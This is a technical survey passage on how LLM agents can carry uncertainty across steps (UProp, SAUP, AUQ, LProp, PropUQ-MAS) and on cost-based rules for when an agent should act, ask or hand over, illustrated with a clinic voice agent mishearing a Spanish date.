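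The translator was a phrase-based system, and most of its errors went undetected even though its output was clumsier than that of neural systems. Newer detection methods may find more of the errors in neural translations, but those translations are more fluent and may give a detector fewer signs of error.

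## How can an agent carry doubt from one step to the next?

An agent can carry doubt forward by recording, next to each result, how likely the result is to be wrong and what else it could have been. Researchers have built several methods for this, and most predict failures better than the agent's confidence at its last step does. But none of the tests started from speech or a translation, and no method can pass on doubt that the earlier steps didn't record.

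### Signals of doubt

Token probabilities are the easiest measure of doubt to obtain, because a language model calculates them anyway. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole output, but this product falls as the output gets longer. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a tool call of ten tokens has a probability of 0.60 and one of 20 tokens has 0.36. Researchers therefore often average the log probabilities per token. Lin and colleagues note that this reduces the effect of length but does not remove it.

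Token probabilities also fall when a model could say the same thing in several ways. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same. The entropy is then

−Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. If six of ten answers mean the 2nd, in whatever words, and four mean the 12th, the entropy is about 0.97 bits. If all ten mean the 2nd, it is zero. Semantic entropy needs several answers instead of one. It is also harder to apply to actions than to sentences, because two nearly identical tool calls can cancel different appointments.

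Verbalised confidence is the confidence level a model states in words or numbers when asked. It works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. However, Lin and colleagues report that training on human feedback can make these statements less reliable and more overconfident.

A separate program can also estimate the risk of an error from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while it produces text. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a program on 512 questions, with each answer labelled right or wrong, and tested it on agents that looked up information in up to six steps. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the program had an AUROC of 0.808 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.753 for semantic entropy. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions need several steps of reasoning, it had 0.719, and the best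 alternative had 0.694. Most of the alternatives had no training on labelled answers, so part of the advantage may come from the labels.

### When a confident step rests on a wrong premise

All of these signals can show high confidence in a wrong action, because the agent, like the clinic's translator, treats its input as correct. If the clinic's agent sampled its next action ten times, it would probably write `cancel_appointment(day=2)` every time. The semantic entropy would then be zero, despite the 40% chance that the date was wrong.

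Acting on an error can make the agent look even more certain. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that a confidently wrong action can produce a misleading tool result, which then raises the apparent certainty of the next step. Mao proposes to carry confidence forward with the formula

cₜ = δ × rₜ + (1 − δ) × cₜ₋₁ × γ.

Here rₜ is the model's confidence in the current step alone, cₜ₋₁ is the confidence carried over from the previous step, and δ sets the balance between them. The discount γ is the probability the agent assigned beforehand to the type of tool result it received, such as a success, an error or an empty response. If the agent expected a success and got an error, γ is small, so little of the old confidence carries over.

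With δ at 0.5, a current confidence of 0.95 and an inherited confidence of 0.6, the formula gives about 0.78 after an expected success. It gives about 0.57 if the agent had assigned the actual outcome a probability of only 0.3. The discount wouldn't have helped the clinic's patient, because the booking system reported a success. The formula also raised the confidence from 0.6 to 0.78 after that success, although nothing had confirmed the date.

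### SAUP: weighting the steps of a run

Another approach is to judge a run by all its steps instead of only the last. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the steps' uncertainties into one score:

U = √((1/N) × Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, and Wᵢ is a weight for the agent's situation at that step. Squaring gives a very uncertain step more influence than it would have in an ordinary average. The method works as follows:

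1. After each step, a program calculates Uᵢ from the token probabilities of the agent's reasoning and action.
2. A small language model estimates how far the run has drifted from the original question, and how badly the latest observation fits the action that produced it.
3. The program turns these two distances into a weight. The simple version adds them. The learned version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers from the distances whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.
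4. At the end of the run, the program combines the weighted uncertainties.

Learned weights can matter a great deal. With Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, the learned version had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.599 for the semantic entropy of the last step. Weighting all steps equally gave only 0.584, so including earlier steps helped only when the method learned how much weight to give each one. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, learning the weights didn't help. The learned version had an AUROC of 0.778, and the best equal-weight average had 0.785.

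The learned version needs runs in which people have labelled the agent's situation, but a developer could get most of the benefit from the simple version, which needs no labels. Across nine combinations of model and question set, the simple version's AUROC was at most about 0.03 lower than the learned version's, and in one it was higher.

A score averaged over steps can obscure a doubtful transcript at the start of a chain. Suppose the first of three steps has an uncertainty of 0.4 and the other two have 0.05. With equal weights, the score is 0.23. After seven more steps at 0.05, it falls to 0.14, even though the first step is no more likely to be right. The score also describes the whole run, so the agent can't use it to identify which result to doubt at the next step.

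### UProp: separating inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each step into a part that arises at that step and a part that it inherits. For two steps with outputs y₁ and y₂, the division is

H(y₂) = H(y₂ | y₁) + I(y₂; y₁).

H(y₂) is the total uncertainty about the second output. H(y₂ | y₁) is the uncertainty that remains once the first output is known, and I(y₂; y₁) is the part that comes from not knowing the first. In the clinic's case, y₁ is the transcript and y₂ is its translation. If the translator makes no errors of its own, H(y₂ | y₁) is zero. The total is still 0.97 bits, all of it carried over from the recogniser, which split its probability between two dates. In a longer run, each earlier step adds a term for the uncertainty it passes on.

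An exact calculation would have to cover every run the agent could have taken. UProp estimates the result from samples:

1. The agent proposes ten decisions for the first step.
2. The program picks one of them at random, in proportion to its probability, and the agent carries it out.
3. The agent proposes ten decisions for the next step, and so on until the run ends.
4. The program repeats the whole run ten times.
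5. It estimates how much uncertainty each step passes on from how much that step's ten proposals differed in wording, and corrects for the length of the run.

On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven methods that average the uncertainties of separate steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. UProp didn't score highest with every model, and an AUROC of 0.628 still leaves many failures with low uncertainty scores. Removing the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07. After the first few steps, inherited uncertainty made up most of the total.

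For a task of five steps, the sampling requires 500 proposals, and the agent has to carry out 50 actions instead of five. A clinic's agent can't cancel appointments ten times to estimate its uncertainty, so it would need a simulated copy of the booking system.

UProp also treats agreement as certainty. If all ten proposals at a step are the same, UProp carries no doubt forward from that step, even if the shared proposal is wrong. It could represent the choice between "dos" and "doce" only if it also sampled from the recogniser.

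### AUQ: keeping doubts in memory

SAUP and UProp estimate the risk of failure but don't change what the agent does. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, present a method, AUQ, that lets later steps read earlier doubts and that triggers a second look when confidence is low:

1. At each step, the model writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of its doubts. All three stay in the agent's memory.
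2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the agent acts.
3. If it doesn't, the model makes three new proposals, with an instruction to address the doubts in its explanation.
4. A program adds up the confidences of the proposals that agree, divides by three, and chooses the action with the highest result.
5. If that result is still below the threshold and the agent has been working from a shortened history, it loads the full history and tries again.

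Suppose two of the three new proposals are to check the calendar first, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third is to cancel at once, with a confidence of 0.95. Checking the calendar scores 0.50 and cancelling scores 0.32, so the agent checks the calendar.

Zhang and colleagues tested the memory and the second look separately in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

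| Agent | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| With doubts in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| With a second look | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| With both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the second look. Carrying doubts in memory added only about two percentage points by itself, but it made the agent's confidence much more accurate. In ALFWorld, the average gap between the agent's confidence at the last step and its actual success rate fell from 0.306 to 0.109.

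A second look can also strengthen a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that reconsidering often raised the model's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, and they call the worst cases "Delusional Confirmation". Successful runs often started with high confidence, so there was less room for an increase. Even so, a model that reconsiders "the 2nd" without new evidence has no basis for correcting it.

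Zhang and colleagues report that the complete method solved 14.3% of the tasks the ordinary agent had failed and failed 3.6% of the tasks the ordinary agent had solved. Both figures are probably shares of all tasks instead, because the difference between them is exactly the overall gain of 10.7 points.

AUQ depends on how well a model can express its uncertainty in words, which Zhang and colleagues report is weaker in small models. They also warn that the extra proposals cause delays that may be unacceptable in live conversation. This is a serious obstacle for voice agents.

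### PropUQ-MAS: following doubt through a group of agents

When several agents work together, one agent may rely on results from many others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, treat the messages between agents as a graph. Each output is a point in the graph, and arrows lead to it from the earlier outputs that the agent used. The program works through the graph in order and estimates the probability that each output is wrong:

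r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π (1 − αₚrₚ)

Here u is the agent's uncertainty about its own work. For each earlier output p, rₚ is the probability that p is wrong, and αₚ is the degree to which the agent says it accepted p. Π is the product of the brackets for all the earlier outputs. An output is right only if the agent makes no error of its own and adopts none from the earlier outputs.

In a simple chain where each step fully accepts the one before, this amounts to multiplying the steps' chances of being right.

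Liu and colleagues give an example with a school mathematics problem. Four painters each work for three eighths of every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one worked. The right answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, while a third answered correctly. A fourth agent, which had to summarise the results, largely accepted the two wrong answers and rejected the right one. It gave its own work an uncertainty of only 0.10. The graph calculation raised this to

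1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.469.

The team tested the method on mathematics, medical questions and programming, with three ways of organising four agents. The models in the main comparison had 4 to 12 billion parameters. The graph calculation gave a higher AUROC for the final answer than the last agent's own confidence in 52 of 54 comparisons. Many of the improvements were small, and several scores were still close to chance. Both declines occurred on mathematics problems in groups where one agent summarised the work of three others.

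Most of the benefit came from adding up the earlier agents' doubts, rather than from knowing which results the next agent had accepted. When Liu and colleagues set every α to 1, AUROC fell by 0.044 in one of nine tests and by no more than 0.015 in the others. The acceptance scores were still informative, because when an earlier output was wrong, agents repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest scores and 97% of cases with the highest.

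The rule assumes that errors reach an agent independently. Suppose two agents both copy the date from the clinic's transcript, so each has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a third agent accepts both. The rule puts the third agent's risk at 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. The true risk is still 40%, because the first two agents are right or wrong together. The rule also can't lower an agent's risk below that agent's own uncertainty, even when an independent source confirms the result.

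### LProp: passing on candidate answers

Shi and colleagues argue that a score isn't enough to correct an error, because it doesn't tell the next step what the alternatives were. Their method passes on a list of candidate answers. Each candidate has a weight, which is its current probability, and 64 numbers taken from the model's hidden states, which hold information about how the evidence bears on it. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights:

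wᵢ ∝ [(1 − α) × bᵢ + α × pᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ)

Candidate i has weight bᵢ from the previous step, and the new evidence alone would give it probability pᵢ. The network computes α, which sets how far to move from bᵢ towards pᵢ, and ρᵢ, an adjustment for each candidate based on the hidden state and the evidence. A positive ρᵢ raises the candidate's weight and a negative one lowers it. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For yes/no questions, α is fixed at zero, so only ρᵢ changes the weights.

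For the clinic, the list might start with probabilities of 0.6 for the 2nd and 0.4 for the 12th. Suppose another patient's record shows an appointment only on the 12th, evidence that alone would give the two dates 0.1 and 0.9. With α at 0.5, the mixture is 0.35 and 0.65. If the network also doubles the weight of the 12th, the final probabilities are about 0.21 and 0.79. The agent can now correct the error because "the 12th" was still on the list.

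Shi and colleagues tested this with question-answering tasks divided into stages. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the first step received one third of the passage. The next step received the candidates and then the other two thirds, but never the first part. For StrategyQA, they replayed search results they had collected earlier. For mathematics problems from the MMLU test, the new evidence was a worked solution and then a check of it.

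The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The other methods were SAUP, UProp, AUQ and TRACER, which gives extra weight to the riskiest parts of a run. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, except on HotpotQA, where it is the F1 score for words shared with the correct answer.

| Test | AUROC, LProp | AUROC, next best | Accuracy, LProp | Accuracy, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.796 | 0.704 | 83.1% | 78.7% |
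| StrategyQA | 0.687 | 0.601 | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.810 | 0.667 | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| HotpotQA | 0.747 | 0.653 | 52.5% | 51.3% |

LProp also had the highest AUROC on all four tests with a second model, Mistral-7B. It used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average and 71% fewer than UProp, not counting its training.

LProp had one advantage in the comparison, because its networks trained on 4,096 labelled questions for BoolQ and 512 for each of the other tests, whereas AUQ relies on prompts and SAUP ran in its simple version. The size of the models may also have hurt AUQ. With Mistral-7B, its AUROC on BoolQ was 0.419, worse than chance. On StrategyQA, the margins of error for LProp and AUQ overlap slightly.

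### What made the corrections possible

Shi and colleagues varied what the first step passed to the next to find out which information mattered. They retrained LProp for this experiment, so its scores differ slightly from those above. The table shows the share of correct answers with Qwen3-8B.

| Information passed on | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU mathematics | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any new evidence | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
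| Probabilities only | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Written summary of the first step's evidence | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Probabilities and hidden-state content | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

Probabilities alone led to far fewer corrections than the full method. Part of the shortfall came from the network that received the probabilities, since another network of about the same size reached 81.9% on BoolQ without any hidden-state content. But it reached only 69.6% on StrategyQA, so that content still seems to matter.

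A written summary of 128 tokens came within two percentage points of the full method on every test. Developers could use such summaries with commercial models, most of which don't reveal their hidden states but all of which can read text. The summary may have worked well because it described the evidence and not just the answer. For the clinic, the equivalent would be a note such as "the caller said 'dos' or possibly 'doce'; the line was poor".

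On BoolQ, the full method corrected 182 of the 291 wrong answers but made 51 correct answers wrong. Revising only the weights, while keeping the hidden-state content fixed, introduced 91 new errors.

LProp can't recover an answer that isn't on the list. If the clinic's recogniser left "doce" off its list, no later evidence could add it, although on HotpotQA the method reserves some probability for "other". The numbers are also usable only by the model that produced them, and the tests used the same model to produce and read them. A speech recogniser couldn't pass such a list to a different language model without new training.

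The tests included no real tool calls, audio or translation, and both models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tests show that a later step can use preserved alternatives to correct an error, but not that an agent would do so during a call, when its own actions determine what evidence it sees.

### Stated confidence over 50 steps

AUQ carries a model's stated confidence through a run, so its value depends on whether that confidence predicts success. Lin and colleagues tested this on four models in three experiments, with runs of up to 50 steps. The agent's confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

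The step number alone can help predict failure, because easy tasks end early and a run that is still going at step 45 has often gone wrong. A confidence score that falls as the run gets longer may therefore look useful while adding nothing to the step number. Developers can check for this by comparing the scores of successful and failed runs at the same step.

Lin and colleagues also found that measuring calibration across all steps together can hide overconfidence late in a run. Suppose an agent always states a confidence of 0.7. If 80% of runs at step 5 go on to succeed, but only 60% of an equal number at step 40 do, the overall success rate is 70%. The agent then appears perfectly calibrated even though it is underconfident early and overconfident late, when it may be about to take its final action. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration separately at set points in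 the run.

Stated confidence can still be useful despite these results, since AUQ used it to improve success rates. But AUQ's tests included larger models, and its agents also used the written explanations and reconsidered their decisions.

### What should a handoff contain?

Researchers disagree about how much detail about doubt one step should pass to the next. A single score adds the least overhead, at a few tokens. It works with any model and was enough for PropUQ-MAS to improve its predictions of failure. But one number can't distinguish between kinds of doubt that need different responses. Lin and colleagues note that an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, whereas a missing fact calls for a search.

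Written alternatives and explanations can express that distinction, and people can read them too. Their main drawback is length. If an agent adds a 128-token note at every step and keeps them all, it has 6,400 tokens of notes after 50 steps. Rereading the earlier notes at each step adds up to about 157,000 tokens of processing, unless the developer stores the processed text for reuse. Shi and colleagues add that old notes can become outdated or contradict one another. Their token counts don't show how many tokens the notes use by themselves, because AUQ's total also includes its extra proposals.

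The most ambitious proposal is to pass on full probability distributions. Lin and colleagues describe a position paper by Papamarkou and colleagues, which argues that every component should report a posterior distribution so that the system can combine them by the rules of probability. This would preserve the 40% chance of the 12th through the whole chain. But every component would need well-calibrated probabilities over the same set of possibilities, and nobody can list all the possible meanings of a long request. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found no agent system that implements the idea. LProp is a partial version, limited to a short list of answers.

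For a single field such as a date, an agent can pass on the full distribution by writing out the alternatives with their probabilities, as in "the 2nd (0.6) or the 12th (0.4)". This takes only a few tokens. Earlier research on lattices and n-best lists suggests keeping the probabilities, because translation systems gained little from alternatives without them. For a long request, a developer could apply this format only to the names, numbers and negations that determine the action.

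The evidence for such a format is still indirect. The table separates tests that used a signal to judge an answer or a finished run from tests that passed the signal to a later step or another agent.

| Signal | Judged an answer or a finished run | Passed on to a later step or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token or answer probabilities | SAUP, UProp | PropUQ-MAS, LProp |
| Semantic entropy | Comparisons in the SAUP, UProp and LProp papers | None of these methods |
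| Verbalised confidence | Lin and colleagues' 50-step runs | AUQ, PropUQ-MAS |
| Hidden states | LProp's error reader | LProp's candidate list |

In all these tests, the first doubt came from a language model reading text. None of these studies tested whether an agent chooses better actions when a recogniser's probabilities are passed to it through a translator.

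## When is it better to stop or ask than to act?

An agent should stop or ask when acting on its best reading of a request has a lower expected value than the alternatives. This depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the agent's confidence. An agent that is 60% sure of a date can safely look it up in a calendar, but may not be sure enough to delete an appointment.

### Setting the threshold from costs

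Let p be the probability that the agent's reading is right, estimated from whatever signals the earlier stages pass on. A right action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and stopping is worth zero. The expected value of acting is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose the agent can also ask the caller. A question costs c in time and annoyance, and for now the answer always settles the matter. The agent then takes the right action, so asking is worth G − c. This is more than acting is worth if

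p < 1 − c / (G + L).

The table applies both thresholds, with G = 1 and c = 0.2, to the first clinic patient, for whom the recogniser gave "dos" a probability of 0.6.

| Loss from a wrong action | Act rather than stop if p is above | Act rather than ask if p is above | Value of acting at p = 0.6 | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −7.0 | 0.8 |

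Mistakenly cancelling a routine check-up that the patient can easily rebook might be a loss of 1, and mistakenly cancelling a specialist appointment she has waited months for might be a loss of 19. The agent should ask in both cases. If it couldn't ask, it should cancel the check-up but keep the specialist appointment.

Both thresholds are versions of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for programs that classify items. As Lin and colleagues state it, a program should decline to answer if the probability that its best answer is right is below 1 − λ. Here λ is the penalty for declining, on a scale where the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. On that scale, the penalty for stopping is G / (G + L), because stopping gives up the gain, and the penalty for asking is c / (G + L). Substituting these for λ gives the two thresholds above.

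The program only needs to determine whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

Stricter thresholds bring diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals λ. With a threshold of 0.90, the least doubtful requests the agent asks about would have gone right nine times out of ten, so it takes ten such questions to prevent one mistake. With a threshold of 0.99, it takes a hundred. Those questions are still worth asking when L is 19, because a mistake is then a hundred times as bad as a question.

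Sometimes it is unclear whether the user wants an agent to do anything. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It did nothing at low probabilities, asked at intermediate ones and acted at high ones. Suppose a clinic patient mentions that she will be travelling on the 12th, and the agent has to decide whether to cancel her appointment. If she wants to keep it, asking her gains nothing and carries a penalty of 0.2. With G and L both at 1, the agent should do nothing if p, the probability that she wants to cancel, is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and cancel if p is higher.

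### Doubt that changes the action

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, express this as

value of a question = Σ P(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now),

where V is the expected value of the best available action and the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent should ask if the result is greater than c. For the check-up, the best action is worth 0.2 now and 1 after either answer, so the question is worth 0.8, well above its cost of 0.2.

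Now suppose the patient has only one appointment, on the 12th. The recogniser still ranks "dos" as more likely, but there is nothing on the 2nd to cancel. Even if she did say "dos", she has probably misremembered the date. The agent would take the same action whether she said the 2nd or the 12th, so it can cancel the appointment on the 12th without asking. It should name the date in its reply in case she meant something else.

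An agent can apply the same test to other requests by running each plausible reading forward and comparing the results:

1. Keep the recogniser's candidate transcripts and their probabilities.
2. Translate each one and have the language model write the tool call it would make, without carrying it out.
3. Look up the relevant records and replace descriptions with the items they refer to, so that "the 12th" and "my only appointment" become the same appointment.
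4. Remove calls that the records rule out, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and add together those of candidates that lead to the same call.
5. Act if the most probable call is above the threshold. Otherwise, ask about the detail that differs between the calls.

In the earlier example with three transcripts, "cancele la cita del doce" and "cancela la cita del doce" have a combined probability of 0.60 and lead to the same call, so the agent has no reason to ask which form of "cancel" the patient used. If she has appointments on both days, the agent should ask about the date.

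A rule that only tries to reduce uncertainty can choose the wrong question. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy. If the recogniser were evenly split between "cancele" and "cancela", asking about the verb would gain up to 1 bit, compared with 0.97 bits for the date, even though the verb makes no difference. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object to information gain for this reason and instead choose questions by their expected effect on the outcome.

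Comparing tool calls covers only the transcripts on the list. If those transcripts account for 97% of the probability and all lead to the same call, the agent still can't claim to be 99% sure. The comparison also requires several translations and model calls, which take time during a live conversation, so an agent could reserve it for doubtful requests with serious consequences. The same method works when a translation is ambiguous, for example between "my contact" and "my contacts", if the translator can supply both.

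### Why one confidence threshold doesn't suit every step

A developer who tells an agent to act whenever its confidence is above 0.9 assumes that the stakes are the same for every action. Dong and colleagues tested this assumption with a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, an agent that calculated the value of each question scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across several tasks and penalty sizes, this method did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

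Acting first can be better than asking when mistakes are easy to undo. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Suppose the clinic can restore a cancelled appointment, and correcting a mistake carries a loss of k. If the agent is right with probability p, acting first has an expected loss of (1 − p)k, while asking always carries a loss of c. With p at 0.6 and c at 0.2, acting first is better if k is below 0.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method with simulated users and a small model, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. But the patient can correct the clinic's agent only if its reply names the date and the slot is still free.

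An agent can also take a smaller step that is easier to undo. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. The clinic's agent could mark an appointment as "cancellation pending" and text the patient the date to confirm.

**Half-finished work** makes stopping worse. Suppose a patient wants to move her appointment, and the agent cancels the old one before noticing it's unsure of the new date. Stopping would leave her with no appointment, a loss of S. If a correct booking gains G and a wrong one loses L, the threshold for acting rather than stopping falls to (L − S) / (G + L). With G and L at 1 and S at 0.5, it drops from 0.50 to 0.25. If the agent can't ask, it should then book a date it's only 30% sure of, which is a good reason to settle the date before cancelling anything.

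**The answer may not resolve the doubt**, because the recogniser can get that wrong too. Suppose the agent asks "the 2nd or the 12th?", and the recogniser transcribes the answer correctly 80% of the time, regardless of what it heard before. Transcribing "doce" raises the probability of the 12th from 0.40 to 0.73, and transcribing "dos" raises the probability of the 2nd from 0.60 to 0.86. For the check-up, the question is still worth asking, though its net value falls from 0.8 to 0.4. For the specialist appointment, neither answer makes the agent sure enough to act, so asking only wastes the patient's time.

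A better question would avoid "dos" and "doce", which sound alike. If the 2nd is a Tuesday and the 12th a Friday, the agent could ask for the day of the week, because "martes" and "viernes" are hard to confuse.

Horvitz and Paek's *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog* (2001) describes their system DeepListener, which combined evidence from several answers. In one noisy session, it recognized "okay" with low confidence, asked again and recognized "yes", also with low confidence. Together the two answers justified going ahead. Its estimate of the user's frustration rose with each exchange, so further questions became harder to justify. When questions weren't working, it described what it had recognized and suggested a remedy, such as adjusting the microphone. Horvitz and Paek had not yet tested the system systematically.

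**The probability may be wrong.** Chow's rule assumes accurate probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that it performs poorly when they contain significant errors. These errors matter more when the stakes are high. Suppose the loss is 19 and the agent reports a confidence of 0.995 on requests that it gets right 95% of the time. It acts because 0.995 is above the threshold of 0.99, but the expected value of acting is only 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, compared with 0.8 for asking.

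### When equal risks call for different choices

The probability of failure only describes what will happen if the agent carries on. The agent also needs to know whether another option would turn out better. Intervention advantage measures this as

A = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h],

where h is everything that has happened in the run so far and U is the value of the outcome, with the cost of intervening included. An intervention might be a question, a check, a handover to a person or a decision to stop.

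Suppose two patients call about check-ups, and the agent's reading of each request has a 40% chance of being wrong. The first patient's line is clear enough for her to answer a question, but the second patient's line has become so bad that her answer would be useless. Asking has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the first patient and −0.2 for the second. Having staff phone back carries a penalty of 0.5, so its advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for either patient. The agent should therefore ask the first patient and hand the second to staff.

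In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how often situations with equal risk require different choices. They returned agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, to the same point in a run and tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Both kinds of case occurred throughout the upper range of the risk score, so no threshold on the score could separate them.

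Zhang and colleagues adjusted a confidence score until its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score did not improve. The adjustment kept the scores in the same order, so any way of dividing the cases with a threshold on the new scores was already possible with a threshold on the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues did get better results when they trained the score to predict how well a handover would turn out instead of predicting failure. With the same inputs and type of model, the average value lost, compared with the best option at each point, fell from 0.513 to 0.094. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when needed, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions completed more tasks than one that relied on predicted failure (45% versus 37%) and handed over fewer (35% versus 48%).

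These gains depend on having a useful intervention. They were small on two question-answering tests where the only intervention available was having the same model check its own answer. In the live test, a failure lowered the score by as much as a success raised it, and the better controller's average score was only 0.03 higher than the score for quitting every task at the start.

An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a second model to predict failures, then either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. If interventions rescue a share r of the runs that would have failed and spoil a share d of those that would have succeeded, they help overall only if the failure rate is above d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was 12% and d was 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent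 failed about 89% of the time, so intervening helped slightly. On questions that one agent usually answered correctly, the same method lowered its success rate by about 26 percentage points, even though the predictor had an overall AUROC of 0.94.

*ReDAct* (2026) describes an agent whose small model passes decisions it is unsure about to a larger model. This may help with a hard decision, but the larger model can't recover the clinic's date if it receives the same English sentence. A staff member who listens to the recording has evidence that neither model had.

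### Where to put the check

A check can come after recognition, after translation or just before an irreversible action. At a later check, the agent has more information about the consequences, but it may no longer have the evidence that an earlier step was uncertain.

| Place of the check | What is known by then | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After recognition | The audio, the alternatives and their probabilities | Doesn't show which words will affect the action |
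| After translation | Whether the alternatives mean the same in English | Can't use the records or catch a wrong tool call |
| Before an irreversible action | The exact tool call, the records and the cost of a mistake | Depends on earlier stages to pass on their doubts |

An agent that checks with the patient immediately after recognition will ask unnecessary questions. If 70% of patients have only one appointment, looking at the calendar first would reduce the average penalty for asking about a doubtful date from 0.2 to 0.06, because the agent would only need to ask the other 30%. But the agent should ask immediately if the whole request is garbled, because it wouldn't know what to look up. Lin and colleagues compare the choice to an optimal stopping problem, in which waiting may bring useful evidence but also risks an action that nobody can undo.

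Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, put a check just before the tool call, in software that runs outside the agent's language model. The check asks for any missing value, makes one limited attempt to verify any fact the agent hasn't verified, and requests approval for any action the user hasn't approved. If this fails, it can hand the task to a person. Across seven models in simulated office and server tasks, the check stopped 87.5–91% of hazardous actions while the agents completed 75–92% of safe tasks. The completion range is a rough estimate because there were only 24 safe tasks.

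This check could easily miss the clinic's error, because the patient does have an appointment on the 2nd. In the experiment, a separate model judged from the conversation whether the user had already approved the action. Given the text "Cancel the appointment on the 2nd", it would probably classify the cancellation as approved. The check therefore needs the recogniser's alternative transcripts as well as the final text, or a rule that the patient must confirm every cancellation.

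Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a request for approval name the specific action and its key details. "Shall I cancel your appointment on Tuesday the 2nd?" lets the patient notice a mistake, whereas "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't. For the greatest risks, a developer can withhold a tool, for example by letting the agent book appointments but not cancel them.

The clinic's best option is to record the doubt after recognition, keep it through translation, and decide whether to ask after the agent checks the calendar but before it changes anything.

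### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the clinic has many past requests with known dates, and the recogniser gave the correct date a probability of at least 0.08 in 95% of them. For a new request, the set includes every date with a probability of at least 0.08. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it will contain the right date at least 95% of the time. If the set contains both the 2nd and the 12th, the agent asks. "Robots That Ask For Help" describes a similar method for robots, called KnowNo, which asks for help when the set of plausible plans is too large.

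The guarantee doesn't require the recogniser's probabilities to be calibrated, but it is an average over all requests, including those with several dates in the set. If half of the sets contain a single date, all the errors could fall in that half, and the agent would be wrong up to 10% of the time when it acted without asking. The developer also has to consider how serious a mistake would be when choosing the 95% level.

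The guarantee also assumes that past and new requests are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption often fails within an agent's run, because each step depends on what the agent did before. It also fails if a developer calibrates the translator on correct transcripts and then gives it faulty ones.

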